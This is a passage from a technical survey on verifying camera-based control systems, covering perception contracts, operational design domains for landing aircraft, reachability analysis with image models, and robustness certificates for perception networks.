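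- if a + b is between 0.163 and 0.415, accept it when the offset, minus twice the heading angle, minus b, is at least 0.859;
- if a + b is 0.415 or more, reject it.

The contract sets no limit on errors that steer the cart too sharply towards the centre, which a disc could not express. It is still stricter than necessary. If the cart is 0.8 metres to the left, points 0.12 radians towards the centre, and perception underestimates the offset by 20 centimetres, the rules reject the percept, even though the steering formula would still move the cart towards the centre. The tree probably excludes this percept because no training image produced one like it. The tree only has to include the harmless percepts that occurred in training and exclude all harmful ones, and many different trees do both.

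The team trained the contracts on 24,144 images for the cart and 7,733 for the farm robot. It then tested them on percepts from simulated drives, with 800 runs of 20 seconds for the cart and 400 runs of 10 seconds for the robot. The table shows the percentage of test percepts that the contracts sorted correctly, with harmless percepts inside the contract and harmful ones outside it. Some contracts use only the two errors, and others use the true values and the estimates separately.

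| System and invariant | Contract uses | Regions where all training percepts were harmless | Other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, strict | errors only | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| Cart, strict | truth and estimate | 91.6 | 53.6 |
| Cart, threshold 1.0 | errors only | 99.9 | 79.6 |
| Cart, threshold 1.0 | truth and estimate | 99.9 | 88.6 |
| Farm robot, threshold 1.0 | errors only | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Farm robot, threshold 1.0 | truth and estimate | 100.0 | 99.5 |

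These figures measure how well a contract separates harmless from harmful percepts, unlike the p̂ of Hsieh and colleagues. A contract can score 99 per cent in a region where the network violates it half the time, as long as the violations are harmful. In regions where all training percepts were harmless, the figures are a better guide to conformance, since few harmful percepts are likely to occur there.

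Astorga and colleagues also ran the older method on the cart. It took 5 seconds per region, compared with over 90 for the decision trees. It produced a result in all 40 regions, while the trees succeeded in 38 or 33, depending on the inputs. But its discs contained 95 per cent of the harmless training percepts in the easier regions and 51 per cent in the others, while the trees contained practically all of them. On test images from the harder regions, the discs classified 57 per cent of the percepts correctly, compared with 96 per cent for the trees. Two researchers worked on both methods, so a bias against the older one is unlikely.

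The team acknowledged that they had not strictly proved some of these contracts correct. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions, so it sometimes returned counterexamples that the contract already excluded. They filtered these out with a second solver and accepted the contract if no genuine counterexample was left.

Evaluating a finished tree takes about 3 milliseconds, fast enough to check every percept during a drive. The check needs the true state, so it suits test tracks with accurate position sensors. On an ordinary road, a monitor would need an inverse contract, such as those learned from data in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2024).

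### Removing bad light and weather

The discs and trees are correct by design, and the team measured conformance afterwards. In 2023 the team reversed this order for two harder systems, the simulated aircraft that lands by camera and the drone that flies through gates. They first chose the share of percepts that the contract should contain, then looked for light and weather conditions in which such a contract is also correct.

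In this version the images determine the radius too. One regression gives the centre of each set, and a second gives a radius that varies with the state, so that the chosen share of sampled percepts falls inside. For the landing system, the researchers wanted p to be at least 90 per cent, with a margin of 1 percentage point and 99.9 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a requirement of about 34,500 images, and they used 40,000.

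A program then calculates the region the aircraft can reach if perception may return any percept the contract allows. The aircraft has to pass through a series of ever smaller boxes on its way to the runway, or abort the landing. If the reachable region always stays within the boxes, the contract is correct and the program stops. If at some moment the region lies entirely outside the boxes, the program reports a failure case. Otherwise it divides the set of starting positions into smaller parts, removes the conditions in which the estimates are furthest from the truth, and learns a new contract for the remaining conditions.

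For the landing, the conditions were the brightness of the ambient light, on a scale where 1.0 is normal, and the angle of the sun to the runway. After twelve rounds the program had found a safe set of conditions by removing many with a brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed an area of almost normal brightness, 0.95 to 1.1, with the sun at 14 to 23 degrees, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its corners and markings. At the same sun angle but a brightness of only 0.4 to 0.6, perception worked well because the sun made up for the dim light. An engineer defining the operational design domain by hand, with one range for brightness and one for the sun's angle, would probably have misclassified both areas.

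Of the landings simulated under conditions that the program had removed, 8 out of 10 violated the requirement. For the drone, where the conditions were fog and light, 19 out of 20 flights violated it. The removed conditions were therefore mostly dangerous, so the analysis was not simply too conservative.

Inside the safe conditions, 98.6 per cent of the 30,000 percepts from 30 simulated landings lay in the contract's sets. About 410 fell outside them, or 14 per landing. Only one of the 30 landings left the region the program had calculated. The totals don't show whether the misses were isolated or came in runs, which matters more for safety than their number.

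### Contracts that bring an aircraft back to its path

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) replaced the boxes with a stability requirement in a later study of the landing system, *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*. A *Lyapunov function* V measures how far a system is from where it should be, and the system is stable if V always decreases until the system reaches a target. A contract is correct in this sense if V decreases for every percept the contract allows.

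A simplified case shows what this demands of perception. An aircraft is x metres to one side of its path, and the controller moves it back at a speed of k times the estimated distance, x + e, where e is the error. With V = ½x²,

rate of change of V = −k·x·(x + e) ≤ −k·|x|·(|x| − |e|)

V decreases as long as the perception error is smaller than the aircraft's distance from its path. An aircraft 50 metres off its path can tolerate an error of nearly 50 metres, while one 4 metres off can tolerate nearly 4. A single error bound for both positions would have to be less than 4 metres.

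In the actual system, V is half the squared position error plus a term for the three orientation angles. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and flies at 10 metres per second along a 3-degree descent. The target is a position error below 3.6 metres, which corresponds to V = ½ × 3.6² = 6.48. Cameras supply only the position, and other sensors measure the angles directly.

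The algorithm learns a contract for the full range of conditions, using regression to find the centres and radii as in 2023. It then divides the states into a fine grid and uses CROWN, a tool that encloses a complicated function between two linear ones, to calculate an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each cell. The bound covers all states in the cell and all percepts in the contract. CROWN is usually applied to neural networks, but here it processes the equations for the aircraft, the controller and the contract, not the network that reads the images. If the bound is negative in every cell outside the target, the contract is correct. If not, the algorithm removes some conditions, learns a new contract and repeats the check. A failed check doesn't show that the system is unstable, because the linear bounds may be too loose.

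The researchers proved that any contract the algorithm returns is correct, provided that the contract conforms. The algorithm searches by shrinking the range of conditions towards the normal ones. They also proved that it finds a contract if the system is stable under those normal conditions, though the final range may be very small.

They ran the method on two sets of images. One came from Gazebo, a robotics simulator, with the same ranges of brightness (0.2 to 1.2) and sun angle (−0.1 to 0.6 radians) as in 2023. The other came from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with brightness from 0.6 to 1 and snow level from 0 to 0.4. For both, the algorithm found conditions in which the system is stable. The safe sets are not convex, so a mixture of two safe conditions can be unsafe, and tests at the extremes of a planned operational design domain don't establish that the conditions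 in between are safe.

Stability is in one way a weaker guarantee than the boxes of 2023. Li and colleagues required V to fall by at least 0.001 per second outside the target. An aircraft that starts 5 metres off its path, with its angles correct, has V = 12.5. At the minimum rate, V would take 100 minutes to fall to 6.48, and the approach lasts under 4 minutes. The real controller is probably much faster, but the condition they checked doesn't guarantee that the aircraft reaches the target by touchdown. An aircraft that starts inside the target does stay there. The advantage over the boxes is that the proof covers every starting state in the region analysed, not just a small set.

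The published algorithm uses the same images to set the radius and to measure the share of percepts that conform to the contract. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a contract fixed before the images were drawn, so the stated confidence is too high. The error is probably small with tens of thousands of images and few fitted parameters, and measuring the share on a fresh test set would remove it.

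### What the measured share leaves out

Hsieh and colleagues warned that p is the probability that one percept conforms, for images drawn from a distribution the researchers chose, not the probability that the system is safe. They saw no way to draw conclusions about safety without knowing how that distribution relates to real driving. The choice of distribution can matter more than the statistical margin, as the drone's very different scores on two samples showed.

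The cell-by-cell maps solve part of this problem. Each cell has its own p, so it doesn't matter how often the cart visits the cell, but the mixture of conditions within the cell still matters. Hsieh and colleagues drew their images evenly from six combinations of three road types and two kinds of light. If LaneNet conforms on every image in five of the combinations and on 40 per cent in the sixth, p is 0.90, but a cart driving in the sixth gets non-conforming percepts 60 per cent of the time for the whole drive. A contract with p = 0.90 can thus describe a system in which occasional misses do no harm, or one that fails on a sixth of its roads. Reporting the lowest p over all the combinations, instead of the average, would distinguish the two, but it takes six times as many images and works only for conditions that someone has thought to list. Conditions that never appeared in the sample are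 harder to handle. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) addresses them by adapting the controller when measurements differ from the training data.

Hsieh and colleagues also define a drive as a sequence of states in a single, unchanging environment. The safety proof doesn't depend on the environment staying the same, and neither does the stability proof for the landing system, since one function V serves all the conditions. The assumption does matter for the images, because a set rendered in steady daylight and steady dawn contains none from the seconds after a car leaves a tunnel, when the camera is still adjusting its exposure. Such transitions have to be rendered and counted like any other condition, unless a mathematical model of the camera replaces the samples.

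The lane controller, the farm robot's controller and the landing controller all react only to the current percept. If an engineer adds a Kalman filter to the cart and counts it as part of the controller, the state also includes the filter's estimates of offset and heading. With 20 intervals for each estimate, the 160 cells become 64,000, and optimisation takes about five days instead of 18 minutes. The images can stay the same, because a picture depends only on where the cart is. But each percept now has to lie in 400 sets, one for each combination of filter estimates, and some of these combinations never occur at that position. To leave those out, the engineer needs to know which estimates the filter can hold at each point of a drive, and that depends on the errors in earlier frames.

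In their one comparison over time, Hsieh and colleagues replaced LaneNet's percepts with random picks from the discs and drove the simulated cart for 50 runs of 3 seconds. The cart's average distance from the intended course was close to its average with LaneNet. Random picks scatter around the centre of the disc from one step to the next, so the comparison does not represent a network whose percepts stay at the same edge of the disc for several seconds, although such a network would equally satisfy the contract.

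If the filter counts as part of perception instead, as in the drone, the percept and the meaning of N both depend on the whole flight so far. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, and the drone's contract needed 5,756 of them for a margin of 2 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence. Successive frames of one flight share most of their history and usually their errors, so a few long flights with thousands of frames don't provide that many independent samples. The same problem affects the drives on which Astorga and colleagues tested their contracts. The cart drives include at least 320,000 percepts but only 800 runs, and the number of independent samples is somewhere between the two.

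## Verification that includes a model of the camera

Researchers test conformance on samples because they generally lack an equation for the images a camera may take, but they have now written one for some simple scenes. A verification tool can then treat the camera, network, controller and vehicle as a single calculation and bound its result for a whole set of states, including states that nobody sampled.

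The calculation repeats at every time step:

1. Start with a set of states, for example all lane offsets between 40 and 60 centimetres.
2. Use the image model to enclose every picture the camera could take from those states. The enclosure is usually a darkest and a brightest value for each pixel.
3. Pass these ranges through the network with bound propagation, the method behind many per-frame certificates. This gives a range of percepts or commands.
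4. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state the vehicle could reach next.
5. Return to step 2 with the new set, until the chosen period, the *horizon*, is over.

If none of these *reachable sets* contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe over the horizon from every state in the first set. If one of them does, the result is inconclusive, because each step replaces the true set with a simpler and larger one, so the vehicle may not be able to reach the unsafe state.

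### Why the sets grow, and what splitting does

Suppose a car corrects half of its estimated offset at every step, and the estimate is always within 5 centimetres of the truth. The car starts between 40 and 60 centimetres from the lane centre, so the estimate is between 35 and 65. A tool that keeps only these two ranges has to allow for a car at 40 centimetres that corrects as if it were at 65, and one at 60 that corrects as if it were at 35. It therefore computes a range of 7.5 to 42.5 centimetres for the next offset. The true range is only 17.5 to 32.5, because the estimate is never 65 when the car is at 40, or 35 when it is at 60. Over three steps the width of the computed range grows from 20 centimetres to 35, 57.5 and 91, while the width of the true range shrinks to 15, 12.5 and 11. The proof fails because the computed range soon covers the whole lane, even though the car converges on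 the lane centre.

Splitting the starting set reduces the excess. If the tool cuts the 20 centimetres into equal cells and handles each separately, the width of the combined next set is 15 centimetres plus the width of one cell, or 25 centimetres with two cells and 17 with ten. But each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells, just as it multiplies the number of grid points in Hamilton-Jacobi analysis.

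The other remedy is to keep the link between the estimate and the state. If the tool stores "the offset plus or minus 5 centimetres" instead of "35 to 65", it computes the first step in the example exactly. CROWN, the tool used in the stability proof for the landing aircraft, stores linear formulas of this kind. They work less well with images, because a pixel jumps from dark to bright as a lane marking moves across it, and a straight line fits a jump badly. A tool that bounds each pixel separately also has to allow for images with two markings or none.

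*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes how large starting sets lead to reachable sets too loose to be useful, while splitting them into small cells multiplies the computation. Its method uses the controller's actions to guide the splitting within a fixed computing budget.

### A camera written as a neural network

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models the camera with geometry alone. The simulated aircraft flies at 25 metres per second, already lined up with a runway 40 metres wide and 3,000 metres long. A network controls how fast the aircraft pitches up or down. In the 16-by-16-pixel image, each pixel is 1 if an edge of the runway passes through it and 0 if not.

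Neural network verification tools accept only networks, so the researchers modeled the camera as a network and set its weights by hand. The network uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network can represent only functions made of flat pieces, but perspective involves dividing by distance, which gives a curved function. They therefore described the aircraft's position by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image, instead of by its height and distance. In these coordinates, the signs of four weighted sums determine whether the edge crosses one side of a pixel, and ReLU units can compare signs exactly.

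The camera model needs 68 units per pixel for each runway edge, or about 35,000 in total for both edges. The controller it feeds has two layers of 128 units. For the lane network LaneNet, whose images are 512 by 256 pixels, the same construction would need about 9 million units per line.

The proof then works backwards, like the derivation of a perception contract. The researchers divided the coordinates into 16³ = 4,096 cells and calculated how far the command anywhere in a cell may differ from the command at its centre before the aircraft could enter an unsafe region. This tolerance is a contract on commands instead of percepts. A separate tool, PeregriNN, proved without sampling that the network stays within it.

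The property was modest, however. The aircraft had to avoid a single unsafe region for 20 steps, or 2 seconds, in which it flies 50 metres. The tolerance was 1.1 radians per second, about 63 degrees per second, so the requirement on the network was weak. Even so, the check took an average of 76 seconds per cell. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report times for 100 random cells and for the first 500. At that rate, all 4,096 would take three and a half days on their computer.

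### Cameras learned from images

Most scenes are more complex than two lines on a plain background. For these, researchers train a second network to generate the image that corresponds to a given state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) traces this approach to 2021 work by Katz, Corso and colleagues on an aircraft that taxis by camera. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against another network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The GAN's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two random numbers, called *latents*, that represent whatever else changes the image, such as how far along the runway the aircraft is.

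Katz and colleagues reduced images from a flight simulator to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Their first generator had 2.76 million parameters, so to keep verification feasible they trained a network of 232,000 parameters to imitate it. They then verified the system on a grid of 128 by 128 cells.

In a harder benchmark by Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), a car brakes for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second from that estimate and the true speed. The starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, are divided into a grid of 10,000 cells. The horizon is 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. A cell counts as proved if the car stops in time from every state in it, for every image the model can produce, and as refuted if a simulation ends in a collision.

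| Image model | Verification by | Proved | Refuted | Open | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the cells in the refuted third are starts where even perfect perception would not have prevented the collision. Under the benchmark's equations, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so a car travelling at v metres per second needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. The obstacle is closer than that in about 32 per cent of the starting states.

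Akinwande and colleagues closed the 3,868 open cells, and their method shows how much the horizon matters. They proved 2,759 cells by calculating forwards from the start, with tighter bounds and cells split into as many as 36 parts. Another 3,774 needed a calculation from both ends. The tool carries the set of states forward for part of the horizon, then works backwards from the collision to find which states could still lead to it in the remaining time. If the two sets don't overlap, the car is safe. Each calculation covers a shorter period, so each set grows less. The cells that Cai, Fan and Bak had already proved took under 10 GPU-hours, and the ones they had left open took about 1,030.

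For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a *world model*, a network that learns to reproduce what a sensor records in a given environment. The model has 28,591 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the colour GAN, whose verification problem did not fit in the GPU's memory. It first uses the distance to the obstacle to draw the scene, then rescales and shifts the colours according to one latent, the height of the sun. The team recorded 240 drives (13,056 frames) in the CARLA simulator and trained the model on 150 of them. On frames from 50 held-out drives, the model scored 0.823 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match, and the GAN scored 0.489. The tool has not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells, and the team estimates that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

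The choice of perception network also affects how much computation verification takes. The colour result is for a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels and has 98,000 parameters. The benchmark's own network uses attention, which lets every part of the image influence every other, and has 1.73 million parameters. In tests of about 10 GPU-hours each, the tool proved 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the attention network. But the attention network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 17 centimetres compared with 38 for the convolutional one. An engineer who switches to a network that is easier to verify may therefore get a proof for a less accurate network.

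### Scenes that move and scenes rebuilt from photographs

A third group of methods bounds the process that draws the image. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, note that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel in an image, so a limit on the change per pixel would have to be so wide that it would exclude almost nothing. They instead divide the image into its moving parts and describe how each part shifts or rotates with the state. For a jointed arm with two links, the first link rotates about a fixed point and the second about the end of the first. Their tool bounds each pixel of each part with linear functions of the angles, then bounds the process that layers the parts into one image.

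The tests used three standard control exercises, with images of up to 100 by 100 colour pixels and a six-layer controller network. Bounding the images for one time step took at most 26 seconds. The reachable sets stayed useful for several steps but widened as the horizon grew, most of all for the arm's second link. They were also looser at the highest resolution, perhaps because larger images are harder to bound or because the controller trained on them behaves less predictably. The study reports how tight the sets are but not the share of states proved safe.

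Sayan Mitra's group at Illinois, which developed the learned contracts, has extended the approach to realistic scenes. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses *Gaussian splats*, which represent a place as hundreds of thousands of soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs or rendered images. To draw a picture, a program projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends their colours. The paper's version of this program takes a range of camera positions and angles and returns lower and upper bounds on each pixel's colour.

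Sorting made the bounds loose because the order of the blobs can change within the range. If several blobs could each be at the front, a simple bound counts all of them, and the pixel may appear white. The researchers replaced the sorting with a comparison of every pair of blobs, which gives the same picture but tighter bounds. In a small example, the upper bound for red fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value they found by sampling was 0.574.

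Large scenes still take a long time to process. In a simulated airport of about 880,000 blobs, the program took 20 minutes to bound one image of 160 by 160 pixels for camera positions up to 0.5 units from the starting point in each direction. The average distance between the lower and upper colours was 0.64, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart, while random sampling found a distance of only 0.07. Splitting also tightens the bounds here, but only gradually. For a scene with pine trees and a camera that moves up to 10 metres to either side, using 200 parts instead of 100 reduced the average distance from 0.47 to 0.41 but increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes. Sampling gave a distance of 0.18.

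In *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) also pass such image ranges through networks that classify objects, detect them or estimate the camera's position. They report an over-approximation error of up to 3 per cent relative to sampling. For a camera that circles an aeroplane, the method certifies the range of viewing angles in which the classifier is right. In their conference slides, they call the pipeline "open loop" because the network's output does not move the camera.

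An open-loop bound may be enough for a perception contract, because correctness already establishes that one step from any state in the invariant leads back into it. If a tool could prove for every cell of states that the position estimate lies within the contract's sets, conformance would follow for that scene. The calculation would not have to be repeated over time, so error would not build up over the horizon.

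The number of cells would still be a problem. If the airport scene's units are metres, each 20-minute calculation covers a cube one metre across. A single line of such cubes along the 2.3-kilometre approach in the group's landing study would take 32 days on one GPU, not counting any calculation for the network. Li and colleagues leave closed-loop verification to future work.

### Light that changes from frame to frame

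The geometric landing camera, the moving-parts method and deterministic world models each produce exactly one picture per state. Light and weather are fixed, so a proof covers only the conditions built into the model.

In the braking benchmark, the latents may take any value in their range at every step. With the world model, the sun may be on the horizon in one frame and overhead in the next, a twentieth of a second later. Akinwande and colleagues held the sun fixed within each training drive, so the proof covers more than the model's training data. It also covers every drive with a steady sun, including any in which a low sun makes the network overestimate the distance in every frame. It therefore needs no assumption about how errors correlate across frames, because the same state and light always produce the same image and the same error. However, an impossible sequence, such as a flickering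 sun, can prevent a proof.

Instead of assuming the worst latent at every step, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, model the environment as drawn independently from one distribution at every step. This can underestimate the risk of long runs of bad frames. Suppose that a low sun makes perception fail and occurs a tenth of the time. With independent draws, 20 bad frames in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. On a real road, the sun stays low for the whole drive, so such a run occurs in about one drive in ten.

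The braking controller and the landing controller have no filter. The braking controller receives the car's true speed, so it does not have to infer it from successive images. Adding a filter would multiply the number of cells, as it would for the lane-keeping cart.

### The gap between the image model and the camera

All these proofs apply to an image model, and none of the studies proves that the model matches a real camera. Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue that this still improves on contracts tested only on samples, because the geometry of a camera is well understood. They acknowledge that their model leaves out image noise and that realistic images may not fit a function made of flat pieces. Peper and colleagues object that such detailed models of one vision system don't carry over to others.

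Learned models can represent more scenes, but there is less reason to trust their accuracy. Estornell and colleagues point out that a learned generator may not produce every image that really occurs, in which case the reachable sets no longer enclose every possible state. Their own method avoids learned images, but they accept that it would need further guarantees to apply outside simulation. Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the system with the image model in place of the camera, and that a more faithful model makes the result more informative about the real system. They measured faithfulness against simulated frames rather than images from a real camera. They also don't claim that their bounds allow for rounding errors in the software that computes them.

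Engineers must still compare an image model with reality on samples, but they can reuse the model, and the calculation already includes persistent errors. Estornell and colleagues, for example, need to divide a scene into its parts only once and can then verify any controller for it. The comparison is harder, though, because it covers thousands of pixels, whereas a sampled test of conformance compares a few numbers, such as offset and heading. A good average match may still hide differences in the few pixels to which the network reacts. Akinwande and colleagues also compared the distances that the perception network estimates from simulated frames and from the model's pictures, which is closer to what a contract limits.

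Peper and colleagues propose to measure whether a model still applies in a new environment. They use recorded runs to build a range of probabilistic models of perception error, and compute the lowest probability of a safe run across that range. They then collect runs in the new environment and calculate how likely the system there is to fall within that range. The result is a confidence that the model still applies and a probability of safety if it does. When the environment changes, the confidence falls, but the safety probability can stay the same. The method gives up the worst-case guarantee and still assumes that perception errors are drawn afresh at every step.

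A worst-case guarantee for the real camera would need a limit on how far any real image can be from the nearest one the model can produce. A tool could then widen every pixel's range by that amount and repeat the proof. For the colour braking model, the root-mean-square difference per pixel is 12 per cent of the full brightness range, so the largest difference must be at least that big. If each pixel can vary that much independently, the bounds on the network's output would probably be too loose to prove anything.

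## What a robustness certificate for a single frame proves

A per-frame certificate needs no model of the camera, because it starts from a picture x that already exists. If the network's output is a number, such as a distance or the position of a runway corner, the certificate has the form

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ε, for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

Here f is the network, δ lists the change to every colour value in the picture, and the norm ‖δ‖ measures the overall size of those changes. The maximum norm is the largest single change. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a radius r allows either tiny changes everywhere or large changes to a few values.

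Most research on certificates concerns classifiers, where the proof only has to show that the label stays the same. When the network outputs a number instead, someone has to decide how much that number may change, and a perception contract can supply the limit. The two main ways to prove robustness are bound propagation and randomised smoothing.

### Carrying bounds through the layers

Bound propagation computes a range for the output of every unit in the network, layer by layer. For example, a tiny network might measure the contrast between two pixels, p₁ and p₂. One unit outputs p₁ − p₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, a second unit does the same for p₂ − p₁, and the network adds the two outputs. Both pixels have a brightness of 0.5, and each may change by up to 0.1. The difference between them then lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each unit outputs between 0 and 0.2, and adding these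 ranges gives 0 to 0.4 for the sum. The sum never exceeds 0.2, because only one unit at a time can be above zero. A certificate with ε = 0.4 is therefore valid, but its ε is twice as large as necessary.

*Branch and bound* removes the excess by treating cases separately. If p₁ is the brighter pixel, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 0.2. The same bound holds if the other pixel is brighter. A real network has far too many combinations of cases to try, so tools split only some units and stop when the bound is tight enough or time runs out. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *complete* verifiers, which give a definite answer but handle only small networks, from *incomplete* ones, which scale to large vision networks but may end without an answer.

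*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) applies bound propagation to a network that finds 23 keypoints, such as points on the wings and tail, in a picture of a parked aeroplane. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. For each keypoint it outputs a heatmap with a score for every pixel, and the pixel with the highest score is the estimate. A standard geometric calculation then turns the keypoints into the *pose*, the aeroplane's position and angles relative to the camera.

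The researchers converted a limit on the pose error into limits on the keypoint errors. They enclosed all the heatmaps the network could output for a set of altered pictures, then used a solver to search this enclosure for heatmaps whose peaks break the limits. The picture is certified if the solver proves there are none, but if it finds any, the result is inconclusive, as with reachable sets.

An earlier method from the same group (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024, *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*) gave each keypoint its own tolerance. Those tolerances had to be small enough to keep the pose error acceptable even if all 23 keypoint errors reached their limits at once, in the worst combination. The braking contract has the same problem if distance and speed errors each get a fixed limit. Luo and Liu instead limited the combined effect of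 the errors. With one vehicle or person added to the background and a pose tolerance of 10 degrees and 4 metres (20 metres along the third axis), their method certified 199 of 200 pictures and the older one 95. With half that tolerance, their method certified 196 of 198 and the older one none.

Certifying each picture took between 9 and 37 seconds on average when the added objects did not overlap the aeroplane, and between 24 and 253 seconds when they did, on a server with eight graphics processors. A camera that takes ten pictures a second leaves a tenth of a second for each, so certificates of this kind are for testing before the vehicle drives.

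### Smoothing the output with noise

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the average or median output. This *smoothed* network replaces the original in the vehicle. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) notes that the original network needs no retraining.

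Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, introduced the version with the median to certify the bounding boxes that object detectors draw. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each colour value and Φ the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For every change with a Euclidean norm below r, the new median lies between two percentiles of the noisy outputs for the unchanged picture:

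lower percentile = Φ(−r/σ), upper percentile = Φ(r/σ)

If r is half of σ, the two percentiles are the 31st and the 69th. If the noisy estimates of a lane offset follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 centimetres, these percentiles lie 4 centimetres on either side of the median, so ε is 4 centimetres.

The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two similar pictures. Changing the picture by δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by at most half a standard deviation, which can raise the probability of an outcome from 31 per cent to at most 50 per cent. In the example, 31 per cent of the estimates lie more than 4 centimetres to the left of the median. For the altered picture, at most half of the estimates can lie that far left, so the new median is at most 4 centimetres to the left of the original.

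The average is harder to certify because a few extreme outputs can move it a long way. Its classical bound depends on the whole range of possible outputs. For offsets between −2 and 2 metres, with an average of 0 and the same r and σ, this bound gives an ε of 77 centimetres.

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, made the average usable by measuring two more things: the standard deviation s of the noisy outputs, and the gradient G, which is the rate at which the smoothed output changes with the picture. Their bound is

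ε = √(s² − σ²G²) × √(e^(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²) + r × G

For the lane example, this gives 1.5 centimetres if the smoothed output is locally flat (G = 0) and never more than 4.3 centimetres.

A version of this bound that also uses the mean and the limits of the output range certified larger average radii than an older method, α-smoothing, in two tests. For a network estimating the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, with ε set to 10 degrees, the average radius was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for α-smoothing. For a network estimating a person's age from a photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, with ε set to 6 years, the average was 2.15, compared with 0.82, and α-smoothing could not certify any radius for 59 of the 100 faces. In a photograph of that size, a radius of 2.15 allows every colour value to change by 1.9 per cent of the full range, or one pixel, but not two, to turn from black to white.

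The age test used 5,000 noisy copies of each photograph, which at ten pictures a second would mean 50,000 network runs a second. Adding more noise lowers r/σ and so brings the two percentiles closer together, but it also degrades the pictures, so the network's outputs may scatter more.

The certificate holds for the smoothed network, so an engineer who relies on it also has to test the smoothed network against the contract. Zhang and Frank note that the α-smoothing guarantee doesn't quite fit this use, because it limits the distance from the original network's output, while the vehicle acts on the smoothed network's output.

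### The distance from the truth

A network that reports "centre of the lane" for every picture has a perfect certificate, with ε = 0 at any radius. It also violates every useful contract. Before comparing a certificate with M(x), an engineer therefore has to add the *nominal error*, which is the error on the unchanged picture:

total error ≤ |f(x) − truth| + ε

For a labelled picture, the remedy is easy because the label gives the nominal error. Luo and Liu included it in the proof by measuring all keypoint errors from the true positions. The table shows how many of their 200 pictures passed each stage, with one object in the background. The position tolerance shrinks along with the angle tolerance, to 0.4 metres (2 metres along the third axis) in the last row.

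| Tolerance for each angle | Unchanged picture within tolerance | No failure in 100 sampled changes | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 200 | 200 | 199 |
| 5° | 198 | 198 | 196 |
| 2° | 190 | 190 | 136 |
| 1° | 97 | 86 | 10 |

At the strictest tolerance, 103 pictures fail before any change is applied, and another 11 fail under some sampled change. For 76 more, sampling finds no failure but the tool finds no proof. Better verification could help only with these 76. Luo and Liu report 10.3 per cent because they count only pictures that meet the tolerance before any change. An engineer who needs conformance would count all the pictures and get 5 per cent.

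The conversion from pose to keypoints is also approximate, because it replaces the geometric calculation with a linear formula. The proof therefore covers the keypoint errors, but it covers the pose error only as far as that formula is accurate.

Zhang and Frank report that 95 per cent of digits are both correct to within 10 degrees and certified at a radius of 0.15. At a radius of 0.25, the share falls to 5 per cent. For a contract, the 10-degree tolerances for correctness and certification add up, so an estimate that meets both may be up to 20 degrees from the truth.

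On the road there is no label, so the nominal error is unknown. Software can partly make up for this when the scene has a known shape. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a check of whether the runway corners found by a network are consistent with the runway's known shape. If one corner is far off, the shape is impossible and the software can reject the estimate. The check becomes less reliable as the corner errors become more correlated, probably because four corners that have all moved the same way still form a plausible runway, seen from a slightly different place.

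### Pictures without a certificate

A certificate covers only one picture and those within its radius, which is far less than conformance requires. Even the next frame of the same drive is usually outside that radius. If the edge of a lane marking, 40 pixels high in a picture the size of the age photographs, moves sideways by one pixel and changes all three colour values of those pixels by half the full range, the Euclidean norm of the change is √(40 × 3) × 0.5, or about 5.5. That is more than twice the average radius in the age test. Certifying more test pictures still leaves the pictures between them uncovered.

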